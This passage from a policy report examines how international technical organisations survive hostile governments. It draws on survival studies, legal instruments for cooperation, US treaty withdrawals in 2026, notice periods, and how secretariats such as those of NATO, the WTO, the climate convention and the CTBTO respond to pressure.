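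A large secretariat is a good sign for an existing organisation, whether the staff protect it or their number only reflects how much governments value the organisation. In a new organisation, a large secretariat will help only if the staff themselves have an effect, so its designers should expect a smaller benefit than the table implies. These statistics count staff without recording what they do, so they can't show how a secretariat might resist pressure.

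### Why the studies disagree about wars and crises

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations tend to end around times of upheaval. In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing organisations ended, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect on endings from war between members, shifts in power or falling national income.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's totals for each decade capture worldwide shocks and include organisations that governments replaced. Debre and Dijkstra asked whether war between two members of an organisation made it more likely to end without a successor. Most of their models start in 1945 and so miss nearly all of both world wars. Their null result is also imprecise. The estimated effect of war in their full post-1945 model is close to zero, but its 95 per cent interval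 runs from about a third of the normal risk to 2.6 times it, so the study can't rule out that war between members more than doubles the risk.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas included the world wars directly in their analysis. The First World War multiplied an organisation's risk of ending by about nine. They estimate that the Second roughly doubled the risk, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

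Debre and Dijkstra's explanation is that shocks mainly end organisations with small secretariats. They note that the three great upheavals in their sample ended only three organisations with large ones. This is plausible, but it rests on a count of cases, and their published models don't test whether staff size changes the effect of a shock.

A change of leader is a much smaller event than a world war, and its closest equivalent in these models is disagreement among members, measured by their votes in the UN General Assembly. Wider disagreement predicted that an organisation would be replaced, but not that it would end. Mattes and colleagues found that new leaders whose supporters differ from their predecessors' tend to change their countries' UN votes. Together, these results suggest that changes of leader may lead governments to reorganise a body more often than to abolish it, though nobody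 has tested this directly.

### When a member leaves

A new leader may take a country out of an organisation, and the remaining members then have to judge whether the organisation can continue without that country. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that withdrawals in general did not significantly raise the risk of an organisation ending. They argue that the remaining members may find it easier to agree once a government with different preferences has gone.

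This is reassuring but far from conclusive. Their central estimate is that the risk is about 1.6 times as high after a withdrawal, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to more than 6. The main models also cover only the year after a government announces its exit, although the paper reports mostly similar results over longer periods. The evidence on several members leaving is just as unsettled. An earlier draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that the risk rose with the share of members that left. In the published version, the estimate points the same way but is no longer statistically significant.

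Which member leaves seems to matter. The risk of an organisation ending was about five times as high after a founding member left. Some founders probably left because the organisation was already in decline. In the 1970s, three founders left an economic organisation of former French colonies in Africa. Its members were already quarrelling over its purpose and its relations with France, and it ended in 1985.

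The exit of an economically powerful member, by contrast, was associated with longer survival. A state counted as powerful if it was in the top fifth by national income or among the three largest economies in the organisation. Of the 51 organisations that lost such a member, 44 survived and 5 ended. The published coefficient is −37, which would mean almost no risk of ending. Models of this type produce such extreme numbers when no case in a group has the outcome being modelled, which here is an ending in the year after the exit. The coefficient therefore shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much protection an exit provides.

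The United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, and none of them ended. One was the UN Industrial Development Organization, which lost a quarter of its budget when the Americans left in 1996. It cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany then decided to stay because of the reforms. Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. The United States later rejoined 6 of the 12, after absences ranging from 5 years for the International Labour Organization to 52 years for a council on marine science.

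The United States is both a founder and the most powerful member of many bodies. The study found opposite effects for these two roles but tested them in separate models, so it gives little guidance on the effect of one state holding both.

### Organisations that exist but do little

Most survival studies would count an organisation with an office, a few staff and no results as a success. Gray tried to measure how common such organisations are among 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. About 52 per cent were functioning, 10 per cent were dead and 38 per cent were what she calls "zombies", which remained somewhat active but made little progress on their mandate.

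She used a yearbook of international organisations to check whether each organisation was active in a given year. For those that were, she compared trade among members with the level predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and shared borders, languages and colonial history. If members traded less than predicted, she classed the organisation as a zombie for that year. She found that organisations were more likely to be fully alive if they could attract good staff and if their secretariats could make policy independently.

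An organisation can look like a zombie when judged by trade while doing valuable work elsewhere. The West African organisation ECOWAS achieved little of the trade integration it was set up for but built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. There is also no equivalent formula for how many inspections or joint tests a technical organisation should carry out, so the 38 per cent figure can't simply be applied to technical organisations.

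About 42 per cent of Gray's surviving organisations were zombies, which still existed but were not in working order. If the same share applied to the large-secretariat organisations in the earlier example, which had a 95 per cent chance of surviving for fifty years, they would have only a 55 per cent chance of surviving in working order. The real figure is probably higher, since well-staffed bodies are less likely to stagnate, but it could still be well below 95 per cent.

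Inactivity is also the easiest outcome for a hostile leader to bring about. The standard datasets generally count an organisation as dead only after ten years without a meeting, so a president could withhold support from a body of work for two terms without this appearing in the statistics. The work might also recover eventually. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation in North Africa, stopped meeting in 1994 after Libya refused to take over its presidency, and resumed in 2012.

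In a policy brief for United Nations University, Gray proposes a method that suits technical bodies better. It compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record, to distinguish a temporary lull from lasting decline. An inspectorate could count the inspections it completed each year, and a testing network could count its joint exercises and the institutes that took part. The comparison needs several years of records from before the change of leader, so an organisation has to start collecting them while its members are still on good terms.

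### What experts expect under present conditions

All these studies draw on past cases, and the conditions that kept those organisations alive may have changed. Verhaegen, Dijkstra and Sommerer instead asked 763 experts to judge fictional organisations in *The Effect of Institutional Design on IOs’ Ability to Deal with Challenges* (2026). The survey ran in August and September 2025, after the second Trump administration had begun to withdraw from organisations and cut their budgets.

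Each expert compared pairs of invented organisations that differed in features such as how quickly they reacted and how independent their leadership was. The experts assessed how likely each organisation was to survive and carry out its mandate if its members were deadlocked, a state withdrew or money ran short. The researchers assigned the features themselves, so a feature's apparent effect could not be due to governments already valuing the organisations that had it. That possibility is the main weakness of the historical comparison of staff sizes.

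The experts gave particular weight to whether member states complied with the organisation's rules. Speed of reaction mattered most in a financial crisis, while leadership that could propose policies on its own helped most in breaking a deadlock. Because few features helped equally against every threat, a designer should decide which threat is most likely before choosing which features to strengthen.

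The experiment measures what experts believe, and they may share mistakes. Many probably know the historical research, so their answers are not fully independent of it. Their emphasis on compliance is also of limited use to someone designing an organisation, who can choose its rules but can't make future governments follow them.

### Arrangements that the figures leave out

The historical figures fit some technical bodies much better than others. They come from studies of organisations like the IAEA, which has its own founding statute and a large staff. The international network of AI safety institutes falls outside this group because it has no permanent secretariat, and the IPCC does too because other organisations created it.

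Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures may be too optimistic for bodies that other organisations created, such as the climate panel. She cites research by Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan, who found that such bodies ended at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992 than those that states founded directly. The panel has already outlasted the three decades in which most of the risk falls, but that pattern comes from her data, which exclude the panel.

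For the AI network, it is unclear even whether the record overstates or understates the odds of survival. A loose arrangement that collapses before it acquires a secretariat never enters the data, so the record may omit the most fragile stage of cooperation. But Debre and Dijkstra cite work by Vabulas and Snidal, who found informal intergovernmental organisations "remarkably durable". It would also be wrong to treat the network as an extreme case of a small secretariat and give it the 60 per cent from the earlier example. That number was only an illustration, and every organisation in Debre and Dijkstra's sample had to have a secretariat and an address, even the two that reported no staff.

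## Choosing the legal basis

The document that creates a technical arrangement determines who can end it and how long that takes. Documents that are harder to undo usually take more effort to negotiate, so a designer has to judge how much protection the extra effort adds.

### Five instruments, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

A statement of intent is the quickest option to agree on, because nobody has to ratify it. The Global Counterterrorism Forum, for example, began in 2011 with a joint statement by ministers. *Sixty-Six at Once* (Jain, 2026) points out that the forum has no formal membership and therefore no rule for leaving. A government ends its part by staying away. Such statements can also be hard to find, and few people will defend an arrangement after an election if they don't know it exists. American law requires the State Department to disclose international agreements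 and non-binding instruments, and the legal publication Lawfare is suing the department for failing to do so. *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a federal court let the case proceed in August 2026.

In an agency-level memorandum, two regulators, laboratories or ministries agree directly on what they will exchange. They can go into more detail than heads of government would, down to data formats and who pays for travel, and they need only the signatures of the agencies' heads. Either agency can usually withdraw by sending a letter. A new leader may overlook some of these memoranda because there are so many, but can also order every agency at once to stop working with a particular partner.

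A parent body can also create a new body by a resolution of its members. The effort this takes depends on how easily those members reach decisions. No single government can abolish the new body, because that would require another decision by the parent's members, but any government can stop taking part. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works this way. Any member of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization may participate, and there is no formal procedure for withdrawing, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

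Congress authorises most executive agreements in advance, through a general statute on the subject. It can also approve a finished agreement by simple majorities in both houses, and presidents conclude a small share of agreements on their own authority. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change shows how easily such commitments can change. President Obama joined it without a Senate vote, President Trump left, President Biden rejoined and President Trump left again.

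Few agreements win the two-thirds Senate vote that makes them treaties in American law. The Senate approved only 19 during Obama's presidency, according to Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*. Almost no other country has two separate procedures for making international agreements, so governments elsewhere mainly choose whether to make a commitment binding and whether to ask parliament to approve it.

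Seeking a legislature's approval can end an arrangement altogether. *Samsons or Methuselahs?* (Swaine 2019) recounts how the Philippines insisted on a new treaty for the American military bases on its territory, instead of another extension by ministerial memorandum. The Philippine senate then had to consider the treaty, and the deal failed as a result.

| Instrument | Who can end one country's part | How fast | Cost of negotiating |
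|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | The government, by staying away | At once | Low: ministers or officials agree a text |
| Agency-level memorandum | The agency's head, or a leader who gives the order | At once, or after a short notice period | Low, but each pair of agencies needs its own |
| Resolution of a parent body | The government can stop taking part; only the parent's members can abolish the body | At once for participation; abolition needs a new decision | Moderate: enough support in the parent |
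| Executive agreement | The president | After the agreed notice, often a year | Moderate: a full negotiation, usually without a new vote in Congress |
| Treaty | The president in practice, though lawyers dispute it | After the agreed notice, often a year | High: a full negotiation and two-thirds of the Senate |

The agreements in the last two rows differ much more in how hard they are to conclude than in how a president can leave them. A designer therefore needs to know whether Senate approval makes an agreement last longer in practice.

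### Whether treaties outlast executive agreements

Nyarko's study is the main attempt to find out whether an agreement's legal form affects how long it lasts. It covers 7,966 agreements the United States made between 1982 and 2012. It uses the State Department's annual register of agreements in force and counts an agreement as ended when it disappears from the register. Only 5 per cent of the agreements were treaties, and 20 per cent of all the agreements had ended by the end of the period.

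Treaties make up 94 per cent of extradition agreements but only 1 per cent of defence agreements, so a simple comparison of treaties with other agreements would mislead. The study therefore controls for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed and that president's strength in the Senate. Treaties still had less than a third of other agreements' risk of ending. The coefficient was −1.315 when the president's Senate support was weak (exp(−1.315) ≈ 0.27) and −1.171 when it was strong (exp(−1.171) ≈ 0.31).

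Nyarko illustrates the gap with a typical agreement, a defence agreement with Mexico from Ronald Reagan's presidency. He estimates that by 2012 an executive agreement of this type had a 50 per cent probability of having broken down, against 15 per cent for a treaty. These figures are probably cumulative hazards, which add up the risk in each year and are not probabilities. Converting them gives 1 − exp(−0.5) ≈ 39 per cent and 1 − exp(−0.15) ≈ 14 per cent, which match another pair of figures in the same paper. The gap between the converted figures is somewhat smaller, but an executive agreement was still nearly three times as likely as a treaty to have ended.

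Nyarko's explanation is that a president has to spend political effort to win two-thirds of the Senate, and only one who is serious about a commitment will do so, which lets foreign governments trust a treaty more. If this is right, the form should matter most when the president has little support in the Senate, because approval is then hardest to get. The two coefficients differ in the expected direction, but only slightly, and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. Swaine doubts that foreign governments pay such close attention to the form. In two arms control negotiations with Moscow that scholars often cite as examples, American senators, rather than Moscow, insisted on a treaty.

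*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) makes a more damaging criticism, that the study ignores how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Parties design many agreements to expire and then replace them. The United States and Taiwan, for example, kept their food-aid cooperation going through four short agreements concluded between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time.

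Her main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady coffee prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Quotas also determined voting power, so a permanent division would have been almost impossible to negotiate. With a limited term, every country could accept the quotas for a few years and then bargain again. Governments revised the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2 per cent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 one. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably not have joined a permanent agreement, because it wanted to keep Latin American economies stable during the Cold War but did not favour cartels in general.

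Renewals can seriously distort a count of endings based on the register. Suppose two governments run a laboratory exchange for thirty years under six consecutive five-year agreements. The register shows at least five endings, although the exchange never stopped. If they had used one treaty with no end date, the register would show none over the same period.

Koremenos also has some evidence that this affects the comparison. In a random sample of 76 agreements that included the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain conditions and to have a fixed term. But she did not rerun Nyarko's analysis with intended duration included, so some of the gap might remain. Nyarko replies that parties may choose an early expiry date partly because they doubt each other's reliability. That is surely true of some agreements, but it does not fit the agreements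 on coffee or food aid.

Swaine notes that the register also does not record why an agreement ended, so an American withdrawal looks the same as a replacement that both sides wanted. And it goes on listing agreements that nobody uses. Nyarko's finding therefore shows that treaties last longer as documents, which is a weak reason to think that the work under them lasts longer. A better test would treat a chain of renewals as one case and measure whether the parties still exchanged anything. Until someone runs that test, a designer should not delay a useful arrangement for years just to obtain a Senate vote.

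### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, in the White House memorandum *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), President Trump directed every department and agency to take immediate steps to withdraw from 66 organisations, 31 of them under the United Nations and 35 outside it. The memorandum followed a review he had ordered eleven months earlier. It is a hard test of how much legal form matters because the organisations had very different legal bases.

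Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that the memorandum was an instruction to officials, who then had to deal with each body under its own rules. It did not itself end any membership. Most of the 66 bodies were informal groups or parts of the United Nations, such as its Department of Economic and Social Affairs, and the United States has no separate membership in most of those UN parts. For UN entities, the memorandum defined withdrawal as ceasing to participate or pay "to the extent permitted by law". The United States still had to pay regular UN dues because it was still a member of the UN.

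The list included both the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty that the Senate approved without opposition in 1992, and the IPCC, which has no treaty of its own. Leaving the convention required a formal letter and a year's wait. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) records the American notice on 27 February 2026 and gives 27 February 2027 as the date of exit. The IPCC has no exit procedure, so the government only had to stop taking part.

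In practice, the United States had stopped taking part in both the convention and the panel well before the memorandum. According to Carbon Brief, American officials missed the panel's plenary in March 2025, the first time since 1988. The government also sent no delegation to the convention's meetings that year, stopped paying its contributions, and did not submit the emissions report that the convention required. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* concludes that the United States might behave much the same after leaving the convention as it did as a member in 2025.

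Senate approval therefore delayed the formal exit by a year but didn't protect the working exchange. This is only one case, and the administration was strongly opposed to the subject. A treaty may restrain a less determined leader more. The first Trump administration left the Paris Agreement but stayed in the convention and, according to Just Security, took part constructively. Nobody can say how much of that restraint came from the treaty's legal status.

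The withdrawals continued after January. The Chinese news site 环球网's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that on 28 September the United States gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which it had joined in 2000.

### How notice periods work

Under the climate convention, a country cannot give notice of withdrawal during its first three years as a member, and it remains a member for a year after giving notice. If it leaves and later rejoins, the three-year wait starts again. Exit rules among the 66 bodies ranged from none at all to waits of up to three years, according to Sierra Club's *What's Next for Global Climate Action After Trump's Treaty Pullout?*.

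If a treaty has no exit clause, a country does not automatically have the right to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets default rules for agreements between states, it can withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The United States never joined the Vienna Convention but regards much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. Omitting an exit clause is therefore weaker protection than it may appear, because it invites a legal dispute when a government wants to leave and does not make that government attend meetings.

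As Jain explains, a state that withdraws is free of future duties but still owes its earlier debts. But international law provides few ways to collect from a powerful state that refuses to pay, so an unpaid contribution may remain a legal claim for years without helping the staff who depended on it.

### Whether a president may leave a treaty alone

The US Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but sets no procedure for ending one. In 1979 President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and Senator Barry Goldwater sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without a majority opinion on the constitutional question. When Representative Dennis Kucinich challenged President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a federal court held in 2002 that the matter was a political question judges could not resolve.

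Most American legal scholars now think that a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval if international law permits the exit and neither a statute nor the Senate's original resolution of approval restricts it. The American Law Institute took this position in its 2018 *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law. The Justice Department goes further. A 2019 law required four months' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on military observation flights. The department's lawyers concluded that this waiting period interfered with the president's exclusive authority, according to *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026).

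Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues that presidents have no general power to withdraw from international agreements acting alone. He proposes a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement would need the same kind of approval as joining it. For a treaty, that would mean the consent of Congress or of two-thirds of the Senate. The rule would stop one person from undoing a commitment that two-thirds of the Senate had approved, but no court has clearly adopted it.

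A court may never choose between these views. Anyone who sues must show a specific injury, and legal scholars quoted in E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* said this would be hard. Lawmakers could argue that the president had cancelled the effect of their chamber's vote. Congress could instead pass a law against leaving, as it did for NATO in a 2024 defence act, but lawyers would dispute whether such a law was constitutional.

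The legal question was therefore still open in late 2026, while the withdrawal went ahead. In mid-November, during the UN climate conference, EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported that the United States had been outside the Paris Agreement since January and was due to leave the wider convention in 2027. A designer should assume that an American president can take the country out of a treaty once the notice period has passed.

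### Routes back in

International law makes it easy for a country to rejoin the climate treaties it has left. A country becomes a member of the climate convention 90 days after it files the necessary document. It can then join the Paris Agreement, which takes another 30 days. A president who took office in January 2029 could therefore bring the United States back into both by the summer.

The difficulty lies in American law. A future president could ask the Senate for a new two-thirds vote, which would be hard to win in a divided chamber, or could try to rejoin through an executive agreement. Galbraith argues for the simpler route of relying on the Senate's 1992 vote. Nothing in that resolution makes it expire if the United States leaves, and the Senate has not repealed it. In 2020 she also wrote that if President Trump could withdraw alone, his successor "does and should have the unilateral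 power to rejoin", as quoted in Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*.

Other experts are less confident. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School told Carbon Brief that nobody has tested this theory in court. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge specialist in climate negotiations, believes the United States would need a new Senate vote to rejoin and therefore cannot do so for now. Past practice supports Galbraith's view, since President Carter brought the country back into the International Labour Organization in 1980 without asking Congress.

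None of this affects the IPCC. As long as the United States remains in the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, a new president can send delegates to the next plenary. Basing a body on a parent organization's resolution does little to stop a government from leaving, but makes it very easy for the next government to return. If a designer expects governments to alternate between taking part and withdrawing, an easy return may be worth more than a slow exit.

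### The legal basis of national bodies

International agreements usually rely on national institutes, laboratories or regulators to do the work, and a new leader can close or weaken these without changing the agreement. If a minister set up a testing institute by decision, a successor can normally close, rename or merge it by another decision. If a legislature created the institute by statute, abolishing it normally takes another statute. A statute protects a body better in the United States, where the president's party may not control Congress, than in a parliamentary system where the government usually has a majority.

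David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 per cent of the American agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. Lewis later found that agencies lasted longer when they had more protection from presidential control, such as a place outside the main departments or a governing commission whose members serve fixed terms. A president who sets up an agency by executive order has little reason to include these protections, so a statute probably helps partly because Congress can write them into it.

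Causation is uncertain here too, because lawmakers may give the best protection to agencies that already have strong support. Over two centuries, 39 per cent of the intergovernmental organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data ended, compared with the 62 per cent for national agencies. The two counts use different definitions and periods, but they suggest that an international network could easily outlive several of its member agencies.

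A statute also protects a body's existence better than its work. Congress authorised a $20 billion programme to finance clean energy projects through nonprofit groups, but the Environmental Protection Agency froze the money and ended the grants. *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong to terminate climate* (Phillis, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a full federal appeals court found that the administration had acted improperly, reversing a decision by three of its own judges the previous September. The groups still could not use the money immediately, because the court gave the government time to go to the Supreme Court.

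The statute gave the nonprofits a case they could win, but they went about a year and a half without the money while the case went through the courts. They also had an obvious injury, whereas a foreign laboratory that stops receiving American test data would probably find it much harder to sue. A technical agency's founding statute is therefore more useful if it also lists the work the agency must do and requires annual reports on its joint tests or inspections. Lawmakers could then see that the work had stopped even if the agency still existed.

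### Setting duration, exit notice and review dates

A fixed term suits the parts of an agreement that will soon be out of date. In technical cooperation, these are usually the methods, quantities and fees, which members can put in annexes and replace every few years. The founding commitment can then have no end date. Each annex should stay in force until members agree on its replacement.

Sometimes partners will accept only a fixed term for the whole agreement, as the United States probably did with coffee. It then helps if the term ends while the government that signed is still in office. Suppose a president signs a three-year agreement one year into a four-year term. The same president can renew it just before leaving, and it then runs until three years into the successor's term. The successor could still use the exit clause but would have to publicly decide to leave. A four-year agreement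 would have expired a year into the successor's term unless the new president renewed it.

Designers should rely more on the notice period than on a ban on leaving in the first few years. The Paris Agreement, like the climate convention, bars withdrawal for three years and then requires one year's notice. The ban delayed the first American exit but not the second. The agreement took effect for the United States in November 2016, shortly before President Trump's first term. He could not give notice until November 2019, and the country left a year later, the day after the 2020 election. President Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office in 2021, so the new three-year ban ran out in early 2024, before his term ended, and gave no protection against his successor. The United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) records a second American notice on 27 January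 2025, which took effect a year later.

How soon a new president can leave an agreement depends on the length of the initial ban on withdrawal (*L*), the notice period (*N*) and the time left in the presidential term when the agreement takes effect (*r*), all in years. The new president can leave after *N* + (*L* − *r*) years at the earliest if *L* is larger than *r*, and after *N* years otherwise. For the first exit, this gives 1 + (3 − 0.2) = 3.8 years. For the second, *r* was about 3.9, so only the one year of notice remained. A three-year ban therefore delays the next president's exit only if the agreement takes effect in the last three years of a term. A two-year notice period would apply to every president, but it would still leave half of a four-year term free of the commitment.

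If the notice period also covers data, payments and lent staff, a departing member that stops providing them should face automatic consequences. The American record in 2025 shows that a determined government may ignore even clear duties. Jain, drawing on the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, suggests escalating consequences for leaving, such as a phased loss of privileges or financial penalties. A technical body should withdraw votes and leadership posts first and access to data last, because the remaining members usually need the departing country's measurements too, and a government that has lost all access has less reason to keep sending them.

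Legislatures can add protection when they approve an agreement. Under the mainstream view, a president can withdraw without Congress unless a statute or the Senate's resolution restricts it, so supporters should ask for a restriction while the president needs votes. A modest one, such as requiring a written explanation to Congress 90 days before any notice of withdrawal, is more likely to pass than a ban. The same resolution could state that the legislature's consent remains valid if the country leaves and wants to return, so the new agreement would avoid the kind of dispute that surrounds the 1992 vote. The Justice Department might still reject limits on withdrawal, as it did for the Open Skies Treaty.

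How often an agreement is reviewed should depend on how quickly its subject changes. Coffee producers renegotiated their quotas every six to eight years, but a fast-changing test method may need review every year. At each review, the parties should be able to change the annexes without reopening the founding commitment.

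## Setting up a secretariat that can act for itself

An agreement with regular reviews and replaceable annexes still needs someone to call the review, circulate the new draft and notice when a member has stopped sending data. If national officials do this alongside their ordinary jobs, it stops whenever their ministers give them something more urgent. A secretariat's staff are paid to keep it going. Organisations with large secretariats tend to survive longer, and anyone designing a secretariat needs to know what its staff can do when a government turns against the work.

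### What the staff do when a government loses interest

Suppose ten countries run joint tests of radiation detectors, and a new minister in one of them thinks the programme wastes money. The minister replaces the officials who handled it. The secretariat still has the past results, the calibration records and the phone numbers of people in that country's laboratory. Its staff can brief the new officials and keep the laboratories in touch in the meantime.

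The secretariat's staff also send out the invitation to the next meeting on the usual date, whether or not any government has asked for one. The minister then has to decide to stay away, and the other nine members will notice. If the minister's office had to call the meeting, it might never happen.

Shared equipment also helps an exchange continue by default. When the secretariat runs the database and services the instruments, results keep arriving until somebody orders a laboratory to disconnect. An exchange that depends on letters between ministries ends if officials stop writing them.

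If the minister has a particular complaint, the staff can look for a compromise. They talk to all ten governments, know roughly what each would accept, and can draft a text that no government wants to propose itself. If the minister withdraws anyway, the staff can look for other donors and ask another laboratory to take over the missing tests.

Governments often try to save money by rotating the chair among themselves or by letting one country's ministry act as permanent coordinator. Both arrangements make the programme depend on whoever governs the country in charge. If two of the ten governments would neglect the job at any given time, a programme whose chair rotates every year loses about two years in ten, usually with working years in between. With a permanent national coordinator, the expected loss is the same, but the lost years tend to come together and may last a whole term of office,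 which is long enough for the people who run the tests to find other jobs.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia and the United States, has a rotating chair and a secretariat. According to the OSCE's *Who we are*, the secretariat assists the country in the chair with expertise, analysis and draft decisions, so it depends on there being a chair. Russia rejected Estonia's bid to chair the organisation in 2024, while the terms of the secretary general and three other senior officials were about to run out, according to the German political foundation FES. SHR Monitor, which covers the OSCE, reported that the outgoing chair asked Finland to help run the organisation as a stopgap. Malta eventually became chair, but from September 2024 the secretariat again lacked full leadership, according to Minsk Dialogue (2024), a Belarusian research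 group.

Most technical bodies would face less pressure than the OSCE, which deals with war and European security. But in any organisation whose members must agree unanimously on every chair and senior appointment, a hostile government gets a new chance to paralyse the organisation each time a term ends.

### Three secretariats under the first Trump administration

*Donald Trump and the survival strategies of international organisations* (Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, 2022) compares how officials at NATO, the UN climate secretariat and the World Trade Organization (WTO) responded to President Trump's first term. It draws on 67 interviews with secretariat staff, outside experts and government officials, including some from the Trump administration.

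NATO's officials had to deal with Trump's complaint that the allies spent too little on defence and with his wish for closer relations with Russia, which NATO was preparing to deter. Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg embraced the complaint about spending. He went on Fox News to credit Trump with an extra $100 billion of allied defence spending, and at the 2018 summit he turned a working meeting on Ukraine and Georgia into a crisis meeting about money. NATO's leaders also used their contacts in Germany to arrange a new formula for the alliance's budget, under which Germany matched the American share. The change was largely symbolic, but it let Trump announce a victory.

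NATO officials worked around Trump on Russia. Together with American diplomats, they pressed the allies to settle the 2018 summit declaration before the leaders met, so that he could not derail it. Stoltenberg avoided the subject of Russia in Trump's presence, and his office coordinated with sympathetic officials in the Pentagon and the National Security Council to keep the president away from NATO's Russia policy as far as possible.

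The climate secretariat had much less access. Its head, Patricia Espinosa, could not get a meeting with the American secretary of state in 2017. Her staff thought the American exit from the Paris Agreement was inevitable and concentrated on preventing others from following. They could do this because the secretariat had spent years building links with cities, companies and regional governments, especially after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009. Within months of Trump's announcement, 1,200 American governors, mayors, business leaders and university heads had publicly committed to the agreement's goals. One American coalition offered to pay part of the country's contribution to the secretariat.

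At the WTO, the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, the panel of seven that hears appeals in trade disputes. By 2019 the panel had fewer than the three members it needs to decide a case. Director-General Roberto Azevêdo stayed neutral, avoided the subject in his public statements and resigned in 2020. His formal powers were weak, and the Appellate Body had its own secretariat, largely outside his control. But an earlier director-general, Pascal Lamy, had moved staff and limited the number of assistants in that secretariat to press the panel to take American complaints seriously.

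Dijkstra and colleagues attribute the differences to four factors: the quality of leadership, whether the staff formed a single organisation under one head, their formal powers, and their contacts outside the organisation. NATO was strong on all four and the WTO weak on all four, with the climate secretariat in between. Because the four factors rise and fall together across only three cases, the comparison cannot show which matters most.

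Outside contacts also partly reflect how popular an organisation already was. NATO had supporters throughout Congress, while both American parties had grown hostile to the WTO, so a bolder WTO director-general might also have failed. The study is meant to explain only how officials responded, and leaves open how much their responses affected what happened to the three organisations.

The climate secretariat is probably the most useful model for a technical body, which will rarely be led by a former prime minister or have a seat at leaders' summits. It had few formal powers, but its staff had made their contacts long before they needed them. *The Survival of International Organizations* (Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, 2025) extended the research to six cases and more than 100 interviews, and again stresses leadership, structure and outside networks. Its summary of what matters does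 not mention formal powers, which is mildly encouraging for bodies that have few.

CORDIS's *Who gets to live forever*, an EU summary of the research, describes other threats that the wider project studied. When Britain negotiated its departure from the European Union, the European Commission created a senior team, separate from its ordinary departments, to lead its response. The International Energy Agency and the World Bank each faced a newer rival, the International Renewable Energy Agency and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. A rival is a less visible threat than a hostile president, because governments can move money and attention to it without leaving the older organisation. The project also found that well-staffed organisations coped better with the COVID-19 pandemic than understaffed ones.

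Some methods that worked between 2017 and 2021 would probably work less well now. Dijkstra (2026), in *Second Attempt at America First*, argues that the second Trump administration has moved faster than the first and against more organisations, no longer follows their rules, and is undermining the American agencies that supply them with expertise. NATO's quiet coordination depended on senior officials who disagreed with the president and kept their jobs for a while. A secretariat whose only American contacts are in a federal agency can lose them all in one reorganisation. Contacts in universities, companies and state laboratories are harder for one leader to remove.

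### A monitoring network for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, is a harder case because the organisation meant to enforce it does not yet legally exist. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a physicians' group opposed to nuclear weapons, recounts that negotiators in Geneva failed to reach the required consensus in August 1996, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote the following month. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States, China, India and Russia.

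The states that had signed did not wait for them. On 19 November 1996 they passed a resolution setting up a Preparatory Commission, according to CTBTO's *The Organization*. (The commission generally uses the initials of the future organisation, CTBTO.) The UN's *Adoption of the provisional budget for the 1st 4 months* (1996) records that eight days later they had before them a provisional budget and a scale of assessed contributions. The secretariat opened in Vienna in March 1997 and is still officially provisional.

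The treaty requires its monitoring system to be ready on the day the treaty enters into force, so the staff had a reason to build all of it in advance. The stations monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Signatory governments can obtain and analyse the data. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, with 89 countries hosting the stations and their supporting laboratories. The secretariat had 325 fixed-term staff at the end of 2025, two-thirds of them in verification work, and its budget for the year was $139.3 million.

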